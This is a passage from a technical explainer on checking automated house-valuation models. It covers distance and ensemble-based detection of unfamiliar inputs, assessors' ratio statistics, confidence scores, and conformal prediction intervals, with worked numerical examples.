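Here x is the list of the home's values, μ is the list of training averages, and Σ is the covariance table, which records how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair is related. With two variables, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the home's values in standard deviations from the average, and r is the correlation between the variables.

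Suppose floor area averages 2,000 square feet with a standard deviation of 500, bathrooms average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A home with 2,750 square feet and four bathrooms has a = b = 1.5, so d² = 2.5 and d is about 1.6. A home with 1,250 square feet and four bathrooms has a = −1.5 and b = 1.5, so d² = 22.5 and d is about 4.7. Both homes are 1.5 standard deviations from average on each measure, but the second has a larger distance because small homes rarely have four bathrooms. If the data follow a two-variable bell curve, 95 percent of ordinary homes have a distance below 2.45, so a threshold of 2.45 flags only the small home.

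The Mahalanobis distance can miss a gap in the middle of the data. In the earlier example of cottages of about 1,000 square feet and villas of about 4,000, a house of 2,500 square feet has a distance of zero if the two kinds are equally common. The nearest-neighbour distance detects the gap, because even the closest past sale differs from this house by about 1,500 square feet.

Both distances can miss one strange value when the many others are normal. With 80 independent, bell-shaped variables in standard units, the squared distance between two random homes averages 160 and typically varies by about 25. If one home's floor area is four standard deviations above average, its squared distance from a random home averages only about 175, which is within the typical variation. A range rule would easily flag that home.

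A developer can also compute these distances from a network's internal representations instead of the raw inputs. Either way, each distance describes a single home, unlike the OOD score of Kang and colleagues, which describes a whole dataset.

### Top-class probability and signal size

For a classifier, the easiest check is to flag a case when the largest predicted probability is low. For example, a model that sorts homes into price bands may fall back on the band frequencies in the ten sales used earlier. No band then gets more than 40 percent, so a threshold of 60 percent would flag the case. The check fails when one class dominates the training data, as in the card-payment example, because the fallback prediction then gives that class a high probability. It also fails when the raw scores diverge far from the training data, as they can in a ReLU classifier with few input variables, because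 one class then gets a probability near 100 percent.

The softmax formula uses only the differences between raw scores, so it discards their overall level, which could help. Raw scores of 5, 5 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as 0, 0 and −5. A related check, the energy score, is −log Σ exp(s_k), where s_k is the raw score for class k. It is about −5.7 for the first set of scores and −0.7 for the second, so it retains some of the information about their overall level.

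A developer can also measure the strength of the signal inside the network, even when the output is only a price. Suppose the last layer adds one contribution from size and one from location to a constant of $350,000. A large house in a cheap neighbourhood might contribute +1.5 and −1.5, while an unfamiliar home with a weak signal might contribute +0.1 and −0.1. The contributions cancel in both cases, so both homes get a price of $350,000, but the first pair has a length of 2.12 and the second 0.14. The check tells these two homes apart, although it would wrongly flag a home of average size in an average location.

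A check for weak signals can catch unfamiliar inputs only if those inputs weaken the signal. Unfamiliar inputs strengthened the signal in the regression transformer of *TAPIOCA*, described earlier, so the check would have missed them.

### Disagreement among separately trained models

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, usually with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The training data should make the models agree on familiar cases but leave them free to differ elsewhere. For prices, the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that this measure does not directly compare the input with the training inputs. Models that have learned nearly the same function can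 agree closely and all be wrong.

Reversion creates this kind of blind spot because models trained on the same sales with the same loss share a fallback value. Suppose five networks would value an unusual home at 850, 880, 900, 920 and 950 (in thousands of dollars) if its full signal reached their outputs. If each prediction moves 90 percent of the way to a fallback value of 350, the predictions become 400, 403, 405, 407 and 410. If the home is worth 900, the error of their mean prediction has grown from zero to $495,000, while their disagreement, measured by standard deviation, has fallen from about $34,000 to $3,400.

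Classifiers have the same problem. A common measure of their disagreement is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts, where entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures a forecast's uncertainty. If one model gives two classes 95 and 5 percent and another gives them 5 and 95 percent, the disagreement is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. If both give 50 and 50 percent, it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, although neither model can tell the classes apart.

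Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Each network was usually unsure about unfamiliar images, which left little room for disagreement. Disagreement between the networks detected these images less well than the entropy of a single network's prediction did. Disagreement did best only on a set of images that other researchers had selected because they made a network confident. This fits the explanation that models have to be confident before they can disagree strongly.

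The evidence from regression is weaker. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the energy of carbon structures. On unfamiliar structures, the spread of the networks' predictions often levelled off or even fell as the errors grew. These networks use units whose output levels off in both directions, like the sigmoid units described earlier, so the result doesn't show that they returned to a fallback value.

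Disagreement can also fall for reasons unrelated to reversion. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, had three networks predict how a simulated robot would push a block. Making the floor slippery raised prediction error to 2.79 times its usual level but lowered disagreement to 0.77 times. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5 percent of normal runs flagged only 2 percent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks used the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes, so none of them detected the new floor, and adding more networks of the same kind would not have helped.

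There is also substantial evidence against a general blind spot. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble without the California homes that had extreme values of two input variables, then tested it on those homes. The ensemble's disagreement, measured as a variance, rose from 0.001 to 0.386. On data rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is a typical spread of about 0.62, while the ensemble's typical error was only about 0.18, so the check exaggerated the danger. On a diabetes dataset, the same procedure barely changed the disagreement.

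In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the members of an ordinary ensemble disagreed 3.2 times as much on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (2024), ten networks fitted a heat-flow problem almost perfectly but disagreed on unfamiliar versions of it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows five classifiers disagreeing in the gap between two clusters of training data, in a small demonstration with a single input.

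Whether an ensemble disagrees more or less on unfamiliar inputs can depend on the size of its models and of the training set. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks of many sizes. For networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement was always higher on unfamiliar images. For networks trained on small photographs, disagreement was lower on unfamiliar images when large networks had little data or small networks had a lot. In both of these cases, using disagreement to detect unfamiliar images was worse than guessing. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that disagreement between random forests shrinks as each forest gets more trees. A lender that compares several large forests should therefore expect them to agree on the value of almost any house, including one of 8,000 square feet.

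Models in an ensemble seem to disagree more on inputs outside their training data only if their predictions move in different directions there. They can keep agreeing because they all revert, but also because they all diverge in the same direction. Rocha and colleagues describe the second case as "consensus without competence". In one of their experiments, an ensemble learned the curve 1/r², which flattens with distance, and then made predictions for larger distances than it had trained on. Its disagreement was only about a tenth of its error, because every network had continued in a straight line in much the same direction.

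### Two tests aimed at reversion

A lender can check for reversion more directly by measuring how close a prediction is to the fallback value and testing whether the prediction moves when an important input variable changes. For a predicted price, the distance is the absolute difference from the fallback value. For a classifier, it can be the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues used such distances to compare whole datasets, not to flag single inputs.

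For the input-change test, the lender raises one variable, such as floor area, by 10 percent, reruns the model, and compares the change in predicted price with the change for familiar homes. In the file of 21 sales used earlier, prices rise by $150 per square foot and the fallback value is $350,000. Suppose the lender flags any prediction within $40,000 of the fallback value, and separately flags any home whose predicted price changes by less than half the usual amount. The grain mill has 6,000 square feet, and the network that values it lets through only 5 percent of the usual signal.

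| Home and model | Prediction ($ thousands) | Distance from fallback | Change after adding 10% to floor area | Usual change | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary home, 2,600 sq ft | 440 | 90 | 39 | 39 | none |
| Average home, 2,000 sq ft | 350 | 0 | 30 | 30 | closeness |
| Grain mill, network that reverts | 380 | 30 | 4.5 | 90 | both |
| 8,000 sq ft house, decision tree | 492.5 | 142.5 | 0 | 120 | input change |
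| 8,000 sq ft house, linear model | 1,250 | 900 | 120 | 120 | none |

The flag on the average home is a false alarm, since the model has used all its information and the home really is worth $350,000. The closeness test would wrongly flag five of the 21 homes in the file (24 percent) because they sold for between $320,000 and $380,000. The input-change test clears all five because their predicted prices respond normally when the inputs change. It also catches the decision tree, whose prediction is stuck at an edge value rather than the fallback. Neither test flags the linear model, whose predictions still respond as usual far outside its training data, but a range rule would flag it.

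The input-change test can also give false alarms. A tree model's predictions change in steps, so a 10 percent increase in floor area may not reach the next threshold even for an ordinary home. Buyers may also pay little for extra space in an already very large house, in which case a small change in the prediction is correct. If the lender increases the floor area but not the number of rooms, the altered record may be less like the training data than the original. Changing several variables in turn, by amounts that occur among real homes, would reduce these problems.

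### Error rates in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks commonly report FPR95. Researchers set a detector's threshold so that it correctly classifies 95 percent of one group, either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs depending on the convention, and report the percentage of the other group that it misclassifies. A lower score is better, and random guessing scores 95 percent.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, compared 17 detectors on 14 data tables, using a tabular foundation model. All the test rows came from sources absent from the model's examples, such as new people or a later period, much as happens when a valuation firm enters a new town. Each detector had to accept rows of known classes and flag rows of an unknown class. The table lists their results beside those of Xia and Bouganis, who tested on nine sets of unfamiliar images.

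| Check | FPR95 on tables (Wu and colleagues) | FPR95 on images (Xia and Bouganis) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, raw inputs | 59.1% | not tested |
| Mahalanobis distance, raw inputs | 63.9% | not tested |
| Mahalanobis distance, inner representation | 59.9% | not tested |
| Top-class probability | 68.1% | 66.6% |
| Energy score | 68.4% | 47.7% |
| Entropy of one model | not listed | 62.1% |
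| Ensemble disagreement | not tested | 78.8% |
| Best method in the study | 50.3% | 43.4% |

The best method for images averages the energy score over five networks, so an ensemble can help even when disagreement among its members does not. The best method for tables, proposed by Wu and colleagues, removes one group of examples at a time, such as all the rows from one person, and scores that group using the rest. These scores show what is normal for new but legitimate cases, and the method compares each later case with them. A valuation firm could do something similar by holding out one neighbourhood at a time.

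Even this method failed badly on some data. On its worst table, it ranked a random unknown-class row above a random known-class row 48.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Fourteen tables is also a small sample. For the related task of finding outliers, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, assembled 2,446 datasets because the previous standard collection had only 57.

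Most detectors look better in tests that split the rows at random than in tests where the familiar rows come from new sources. The Mahalanobis distance in the inner representation ranked 85.6 percent of such pairs correctly under random splits and 73.6 percent with new sources. A lender that tests its check on a random sample of past sales may therefore get far more false alarms in a new town than the test suggested.

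In a simplified model of how tabular foundation models predict, Wu and colleagues also prove that the top-class probability reverts to its default far from the examples. Confidence did fall with distance on one table, but on three others distant rows received higher confidence, and top-class probability ranked the pairs correctly only 13 to 23 percent of the time. A nearest-neighbour check ranked 83 to 86 percent of pairs correctly on two of those three tables.

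### Unfamiliar does not always mean wrong

A detector can correctly identify that the inputs have changed and still be a poor guide to whether the prediction is reliable. *When to Trust a PFN* tested checks on batches of 128 cases, with thresholds meant to give false alarms on 5 percent of unchanged batches. On an income dataset, the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis checks raised an alarm on every shifted batch, even though the model's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher on the shifted cases than on the original cases.

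In that study, the nearest-neighbour distance check caught at least 95 percent of the batches in six of the seven datasets where the shift did real damage, but it couldn't distinguish harmful shifts from inputs that were merely new. The paper proposes a check that briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch, then measures how much this interferes with its answers on known cases. Of the methods tested, this one best balanced catching harmful shifts against avoiding false alarms, although it still raised many false alarms on several harmless shifts. It needs a batch of inputs, so it can't check the prediction for a single home.

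Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that distance from the training data can mislead, because the data may determine the answer at a far point but not at a nearer one. They trained models on 1,200 points of the function sin(x² + y²), all between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, then asked for values between 2.2 and 4 units away. The sine function repeats every 2π, about 6.28, so the training data covers some of these distant points indirectly. At 3 units from the centre, x² + y² is 9. Subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which lies inside the training range of 1 to 4.84, so anyone who knows that the sine repeats can work out the answer from the training data. The point at 2.5 units is nearer, but the training data doesn't determine its answer in this way, because x² + y² is 6.25 and subtracting 6.28 gives a number outside the training range.

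In this sense, the data determined the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant queries. These queries were further from the training points on average than the others (1.16 compared with 0.82), and an ensemble of six networks disagreed more about them (0.78 compared with 0.57). Checks based on distance and ensemble disagreement therefore tended to rank them as more uncertain. Yet a program that searched for a formula recovered the exact rule and answered them with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

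Rocha and colleagues call it a false abstention when a distance check rejects those queries. That is true for the program with the formula, but not for the networks. The networks' average error was 4.43 on the determined queries and 4.21 on the rest, for a function that stays between −1 and 1, so anyone relying on them should have rejected both kinds. The program also had the sine function among its building blocks, and when the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula. The experiment shows that a query far from the data can still be answerable, but a lender needs to know whether its own model can give the right answer, and there is no known formula for house prices to check this against.

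### What to do after a flag

A reviewer should first check the record for typing errors, because they are the easiest problem to fix. If the nine bathrooms turn out to be two, the lender can correct the entry and run the model again.

If the record is correct, the model can abstain. In selective prediction, which Blørstad and colleagues use to test their uncertainty estimates, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. A lender with 10,000 applications and enough staff to review 200 could set the threshold to flag the 2 percent with the highest uncertainty. Abstaining only withholds the prediction, so the lender still has to decide on each flagged application.

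Gathering data makes sense when the same kind of home comes up often. If a lender sees dozens of lakeside villas each month, it can obtain past sales of similar villas, retrain the model on some of them and test it on sales left out of the training. For a single grain mill, one or two extra sales would hardly change the model, so an appraiser who can inspect the building and look for comparable mills is the better choice.

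Whether appraising the flagged homes is worthwhile depends on how often the model is badly wrong about them. Suppose an appraisal costs $600 and prevents a loss of $20,000 whenever the model is badly wrong. Appraisals are then worthwhile if the model is badly wrong on more than 3 percent of the flagged homes. Now suppose 100 of the 10,000 homes are unfamiliar, and the model is badly wrong on half of those and none of the others. A check that flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar homes and 59 percent of the familiar ones would send 5,936 homes to appraisers, but the model would be badly wrong on only 0.8 percent of them. The appraisals would cost about $3.6 million and prevent losses of about $950,000. With a stricter threshold that flags half the unfamiliar homes and 1 percent of the familiar ones, the lender would appraise 149 homes for about $89,000 and prevent losses of $500,000.

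## Checks against outcomes, and error ranges

A lender can measure how often its model is badly wrong about flagged homes only by checking the ones whose sale prices it knows. It can use the same sales to work out how wide a valuation's error range should be.

### Holding out a whole segment

A random test split contains few homes unlike those in the training data. To test on more of them, a developer can remove a whole segment from the training data, such as one district, every converted barn or every home above a certain size, then retrain the model and use it to value the removed homes. The International Association of Assessing Officers' *Standard on Automated Valuation Models (AVMs)* (2018) recommends testing models on held-out samples, and holding out a whole segment is a stricter form of that test.

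The error on unfamiliar inputs needs a baseline. Suppose a file has 60 lakeside villas, and a model trained without them has a median error of 22 percent on them. The error may be high because the villas are unfamiliar to the model or because they are hard to price. To find out, the developer retrains the model with 48 of the villas included, tests it on the other 12, and repeats this with a different 12 each time until every villa has been tested once. If the median error falls to 9 percent, unfamiliarity accounts for 13 percentage points. If it falls only to 20 percent, adding more villas would hardly help, and the records probably lack something that buyers pay for.

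The developer should choose the held-out segment by recorded facts, such as the largest floor areas or the best construction grades, because holding out the top price band exaggerates the error. Suppose homes with identical records sell for $400,000, $500,000 or $600,000, equally often. If the developer removes every sale above $550,000, the model learns an average of $450,000 and undervalues the removed homes by $150,000. A model trained on all the sales would predict $500,000 and still undervalue those homes by $100,000, so two thirds of the error comes from selecting homes by their price.

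A good result for one segment is weak evidence that the model will do well on another. A model that extends its trend correctly to large houses may still fail on a building type missing from its training data, so a developer should test several segments and look at the worst result.

### Error, spread and slope by unfamiliarity

The developer can also sort the test homes by a distance check from the previous section, divide them into groups, and plot each group's typical error and the spread of its predictions. Rising error alone does not show why the model fails. Two slopes help to explain it:

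slope of predictions on prices = Cov(prediction, price) / Var(price)

slope of prices on predictions = Cov(prediction, price) / Var(prediction)

On familiar homes, a least-squares model's first slope equals its R² and its second slope is 1. The table shows how a model with an R² of 0.8 behaves on three kinds of unfamiliar group. Each group's average price equals the fallback value, and amounts are in thousands of dollars.

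| Group | Spread of prices | Spread of predictions | Typical error | Predictions on prices | Prices on predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar homes | 150 | 134 | 67 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, half the signal lost | 150 | 67 | 95 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar, signal doubled | 150 | 268 | 150 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar, but more alike in price | 87 | 55 | 67 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first slope falls to 0.4 both when the model reverts and when the homes merely have similar prices. The second slope distinguishes the two cases. It rises from 1 to 2 when the model reverts, because each dollar of difference between two predictions then corresponds to two dollars of difference in price, but it stays at 1 when the homes merely have similar prices. If the model diverges and its signal doubles, the second slope falls to 0.5.

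An analyst doesn't need many sales to detect an effect this strong. With 30 homes in the group that lost half its signal, the second slope has a standard error of about 0.18, so an analyst could easily tell a slope of 2 from a slope of 1. If a decision tree gives every home in a group the same edge value, the first slope is zero and the second is undefined, because the predictions have no variance.

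### The assessors' ratio statistics

Tax assessors have their own checks, and IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), a draft published in May, covers the main ones. They start from the ratio rᵢ = Aᵢ / Sᵢ, where Aᵢ is the valuation of home i and Sᵢ is its sale price. The median ratio is m.

The median ratio measures the overall level of the valuations. A value of 1 means half the homes have valuations at or above their sale price, and IAAO accepts values from 0.90 to 1.10.

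The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how far the ratios typically are from the median, as a percentage of it:

COD = (100 / m) × (1/n) Σ |rᵢ − m|

The price-related differential (PRD) compares the plain average of the ratios with an average that gives each dollar equal weight:

PRD = mean ratio / (Σ Aᵢ / Σ Sᵢ)

If the model undervalues expensive homes, the total valuation is too low and the PRD rises above 1. The draft treats a PRD of 0.98 to 1.03 as a sign of good equity.

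The price-related bias (PRB) is the slope b of a fitted line:

(rᵢ − m) / m = a + b × log₂(Vᵢ), where Vᵢ = ½ (Sᵢ + Aᵢ / m)

V stands in for the home's true value. Because the logarithm has base 2, a PRB of −0.10 means that the ratio falls by about 10 percent of the median each time V doubles. A PRB within 0.05 of zero tends to indicate good equity.

The following ten sales, in thousands of dollars, come from a model that reverts on unusual homes.

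| Home | Valuation | Sale price | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 196 | 200 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary | 260 | 250 | 1.04 |
| Ordinary | 291 | 300 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary | 303 | 300 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary | 336 | 350 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary | 412 | 400 | 1.03 |
| Ordinary | 396 | 400 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | 510 | 500 | 1.02 |
| Unusual | 300 | 250 | 1.20 |
| Unusual | 400 | 500 | 0.80 |

| Statistic | All ten | Eight ordinary | Two unusual |
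| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median absolute error | 3% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Median ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COD | 6% | 2.5% | 20% |
| PRD | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

A firm that published only the first column could advertise a median error of 3 percent. The median ratio is 1.00 even for the unusual homes, because one valuation is too high and the other too low. The PRB for all ten homes is −0.08, outside the recommended range, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.10, so it would not establish a bias. Two unusual sales are also too few to prove much. When a group is this small, IAAO suggests using sales from more years, combining similar groups or commissioning independent valuations.

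The statistics can also conflict in a larger sample. In IAAO's demonstration report, a sample of 54 sales has a PRD of 0.993, which is within the recommended range, but a PRB of 0.187, with an interval from 0.067 to 0.308. Measured by PRB, the ratio rises by nearly a fifth each time the value doubles.

Official results also show why one statistic is not enough. In the Idaho State Tax Commission's 2025 studies (2026), 9.8 percent of the property categories tested failed the COD standard, while 43.2 percent failed the PRD standard. The PRD is highly sensitive to unusual ratios and prices, so a few sales may have caused some of the PRD failures.

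IAAO has not settled on a replacement for the 2013 version, which is still in force. Its draft makes a new Vertical Equity Indicator the primary measure of whether cheap and expensive homes are treated equally. After members objected, the board agreed in July that other measures could be used too, according to IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026), and the committee is preparing a third draft.

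### How sorting by price creates an apparent bias

Noisy sale prices can make cheap homes look overvalued even if the assessor valued every home correctly, because a low sale price both raises a home's ratio of assessed value to sale price and puts it among the cheaper homes.

To see how large this effect is, let a be the percentage error in a valuation and s the percentage by which bargaining moved the price. For small errors the ratio is about 1 + a − s. If a and s are unrelated to each other and to the home's true value, the covariance of the ratio with the logarithm of the sorting variable is

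- sorted by sale price: −Var(s)
- sorted by valuation: +Var(a)
- sorted by the average of the two: ½ (Var(a) − Var(s))

Sorting by valuation creates the opposite illusion, that expensive homes are overvalued. Sorting by the average of sale price and valuation cancels both effects if the two kinds of error are equally large, which is why the PRB formula uses V.

Suppose bargaining moves prices by 10 percent, so Var(s) is 0.01. In the rural file described earlier, where log prices had a standard deviation of about 0.56, sorting by price would create a false slope of only −0.02 per doubling. In a uniform suburb where true values vary by about 20 percent, the false slope would be −0.14, well outside the recommended range. This is one reason IAAO warns that equity tests mean less within a narrow range of values.

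An AVM's errors are related to true value because missing information lowers its valuations of expensive homes. Part of the slope in a price-sorted analysis therefore reflects real undervaluation of those owners' homes, but it isn't evidence of reversion. Grouping homes by how unfamiliar they are to the model avoids using price both to sort the homes and to calculate the errors.

### Confidence scores and forecast standard deviation

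Many AVMs attach a measure of reliability to each valuation. One such measure, the forecast standard deviation (FSD), is the model's estimate of its typical percentage error. According to *When generating an automated valuation for a property, how are Confidence Scores*, a help page from the US valuation company HouseCanary, the later sale price should fall within one FSD of the estimate about 68 percent of the time. With an FSD of 8 percent, the range for a $440,000 valuation is about $405,000 to $475,000. HouseCanary's confidence score is the FSD in a different form.

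Other companies use different scales. Dohnert (2025), in *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*, gives the example of three providers that score the same property as "92", "B" and "High". Each company designed its score for its own model, so a lender could not convert one into another without testing both against sales.

The US mortgage industry now has a common scale for confidence in property valuations, the Common Confidence Score. MISMO (2026), the industry's standards organisation, announced in April that the score had reached the final stage of approval. MBA Newslink's *MISMO Common Confidence Score Reaches Recommendation Status* lists six providers that had implemented it: Clear Capital, Consolidated Analytics, Cotality, ICE, Quantarium and Veros. Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026) describes the score as the probability that a valuation is within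 10 percent of the true market value. If errors follow a bell curve, a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 7 percent corresponds to a score of about 85 percent, and an FSD of 10 percent to a score of 68 percent. The score does not show how large the errors beyond 10 percent are. Two models can both score 85 percent even if, in the remaining cases, one is usually wrong by 12 percent and the other by 60 percent.

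A common definition also doesn't change how accurate each model is, as the Appraisal Institute points out in *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026). The institute expects lower scores for homes with unique designs, unusual amounts of land or high-end custom features, but the scores will be lower only if the model's data includes those features. The architect-designed house in the earlier example looked like an ordinary house in the county's file, so its $440,000 valuation could have had a high score even though the house was worth $900,000.

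To test a score, a lender can collect valuations that scored about 85 percent, wait for the homes to sell, and count how many valuations were within 10 percent of the sale price. The valuations must date from before the homes went on the market, because later ones may incorporate the asking price. If the score is correct, the share within 10 percent should fall between about 81.5 and 88.5 percent in most tests of 400 sales.

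Market value is not directly observable, though, and the sale price is a noisy substitute. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 7 percent and bargaining adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5 percent, only about 75 percent of sale prices will be within 10 percent of the valuation. A score of 85 percent would then look too high when checked against sale prices, even if it is correct for market value.

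An average can also hide poor results for unusual homes. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a score of 85 percent, and 850 of the valuations are within 10 percent, so the score is correct overall. If 950 of the homes are ordinary and account for 831 of those 850 valuations, only 19 of the 50 unusual homes were valued that accurately, a success rate of 38 percent.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets error ranges from a model's observed errors instead of the model's own estimate of them. It works with any model and doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes the common "split" version, which divides past cases into a training set and a calibration set kept out of training.

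Suppose a firm trains a model, then values 19 calibration homes whose prices it knows. In order of size, the absolute errors in thousands of dollars are

2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 32, 37, 45, 90

For n calibration homes and a permitted miss rate γ, the firm takes the error in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up

For a 90 percent interval, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is $45,000. A new home with a valuation of $350,000 therefore gets an interval from $305,000 to $395,000.

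This rule works because, if the new home comes from the same source as the calibration homes, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the firm puts all 20 errors in order. The interval contains the price whenever the new error takes one of the first 18 places, which has probability 18/20, or 90 percent. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new home. With only eight calibration homes, k would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth calibration error, so the firm can't give a finite 90 percent interval.

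The argument holds even for a poor model. A program that assigned every home the fallback value would also reach 90 percent coverage, but its intervals would be wider.

Conformal prediction's guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration homes and the new home is equally likely. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement and attributes the guarantee to it. A home from a new district does not meet this condition.

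Even when the condition holds, the 90 percent is an average. Suppose one home in twenty is unusual and the intervals contain the price for only 40 percent of those. If they contain it for 92.6 percent of the others, overall coverage is

0.95 × 92.6 + 0.05 × 40 ≈ 90 percent

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage of a particular firm's intervals typically differs from 90 percent by about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration homes, and by about 1 point with 1,000.

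In this version every home gets an interval of the same width, ±45, however unfamiliar it is. Dividing each error by the model's predicted spread would let the width vary, but some networks predict a narrow spread on unfamiliar inputs, so the homes that need the widest intervals would get the narrowest. Calibrating unusual homes separately is safer. If the firm has 19 of them and the 18th smallest error is 210, an unusual home gets an interval of ±210. The 90 percent then applies to that group, although a grain mill may still differ greatly from the other homes in it.

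Another version, full conformal prediction, can return larger sets of answers where data is scarce. It adds the new case to the training data with each possible answer in turn, retrains the model, and keeps the answers that then fit well enough. One added example hardly changes the model if it has seen many similar cases, but if it has seen few, retraining shifts its prediction toward whichever answer is being tried, so more wrong answers fit well enough to be kept. Zargarbashi and colleagues show that the difference in size between full and split sets reflects a mix of this effect and the accuracy gained by training on more data. They tested the method on classifying images and nodes in a graph, not on prices, and retraining for every possible answer takes a lot of computing.

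### Weighting the calibration homes

If the mix of homes changes but the relation between inputs and prices does not, a firm can correct the interval with the weights introduced earlier, w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x), where the calibration homes come from the training distribution. Each calibration error now counts according to its weight, and the new home's own unknown error counts as infinitely large. The interval uses the smallest error q for which

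(sum of the weights of all calibration errors up to q) / (sum of all weights, including the new home's) ≥ 0.9

Suppose the three largest of the 19 errors, 37, 45 and 90, belong to lakeside villas, and the firm now receives more requests for villas. It gives each ordinary home a weight of 1 and each villa a weight of 2. For a new villa, the total weight, including the new villa's own, is 16 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 24, and 90 percent of that is 21.6. The errors up to 45 have a combined weight of only 20, but those up to 90 have 22, so the interval is ±90, twice as wide as before.

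With a weight of 4 for each villa, the total weight is 32, and a 90 percent interval must cover 28.8 of it. All 19 errors together have a weight of only 28, so no finite interval qualifies. Three villas are too few to support a 90 percent claim when villas make up a growing share of the firm's business.

The grain mill is the extreme case. Its p_train(x) is zero, so its weight is infinite and the calibration errors have no effect on the interval. The method then correctly returns an unbounded interval, which the lender should treat as an abstention. But software has to estimate the weights, and it may estimate a moderate weight where the true one is infinite. The resulting interval would be finite but have no guarantee. Weighting also doesn't help after a market crash, because the relation between inputs and prices has changed.

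### Coverage on real house prices

Geerts and colleagues' comparison of four housing markets shows how far actual coverage can fall below the target. For the boosted trees, they aimed for 90 percent coverage, using a form of conformal prediction designed for data that changes over time. Among the three language models, Llama 3.1 70B had the best coverage in every market except Beijing.

| Share of prices inside the range | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
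| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, conformal | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, own range | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |

If true coverage were 90 percent, coverage in a sample of 1,000 homes would rarely differ from it by more than 2 points, so the shortfalls in Barcelona and Beijing are probably real. Geerts and colleagues attribute the Beijing shortfall to price trends that the method did not fully correct for. The conformal intervals were also wide, averaging about €317,000 in Flanders, a third of the highest price in the data.

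These figures cover all the test homes together, so they don't show whether the misses were concentrated among unusual homes. The average could be 90.5 percent even if they were.

### Monitoring after release

The lender can track the share of unfamiliar inputs and the spread of the predictions from the first day a model is in use. Errors take longer to measure because sale prices arrive months later, and the market may have moved by then. If a model values a home at $400,000 in January and the home sells for $424,000 in July, after prices generally rose 6 percent, the valuation was exactly right. IAAO's draft therefore allows analysts to adjust sale prices back to the valuation date. It recommends a ratio study at least once a year, and four in any year when the assessor revalues every home.

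Sale prices are available only for homes that sell, and those homes may not be typical. Suppose a lender has 900 ordinary and 100 unusual homes on its books. In a year, 6 percent of the ordinary homes sell (54 sales) but only 2 percent of the unusual ones do (2 sales). If valuations are badly wrong for 5 percent of ordinary homes and 50 percent of unusual ones, the true rate of bad valuations across all 1,000 homes is 9.5 percent, but the expected rate among the 56 sales is only 6.6 percent.

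The lender can correct this by giving each unusual sale three times the weight of an ordinary one, which brings the expected rate back to 9.5 percent. The estimate then depends heavily on two sales. It also assumes that unusual homes that sell resemble those that don't, but the owners of the strangest homes may have tried to sell and found no buyer.

The lender's own decisions can also prevent outcomes from being observed. If the model undervalues a home and the lender refuses the loan, the purchase may fall through, leaving no sale price to check the estimate against. If the model overvalues a home, the loan goes ahead, but the lender may not learn what the home would fetch until the owner sells or defaults.

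Another problem in property assessment is sales chasing, which means changing the valuations of sold homes to match their sale prices. Suppose an assessor values a street of identical homes at $350,000 each, three of them sell for $400,000, and the assessor raises only those three to $400,000. A ratio study of the three sales would show a median ratio of 1.00 and a COD of zero, even though the unsold homes are still valued at 0.875 of their market value.

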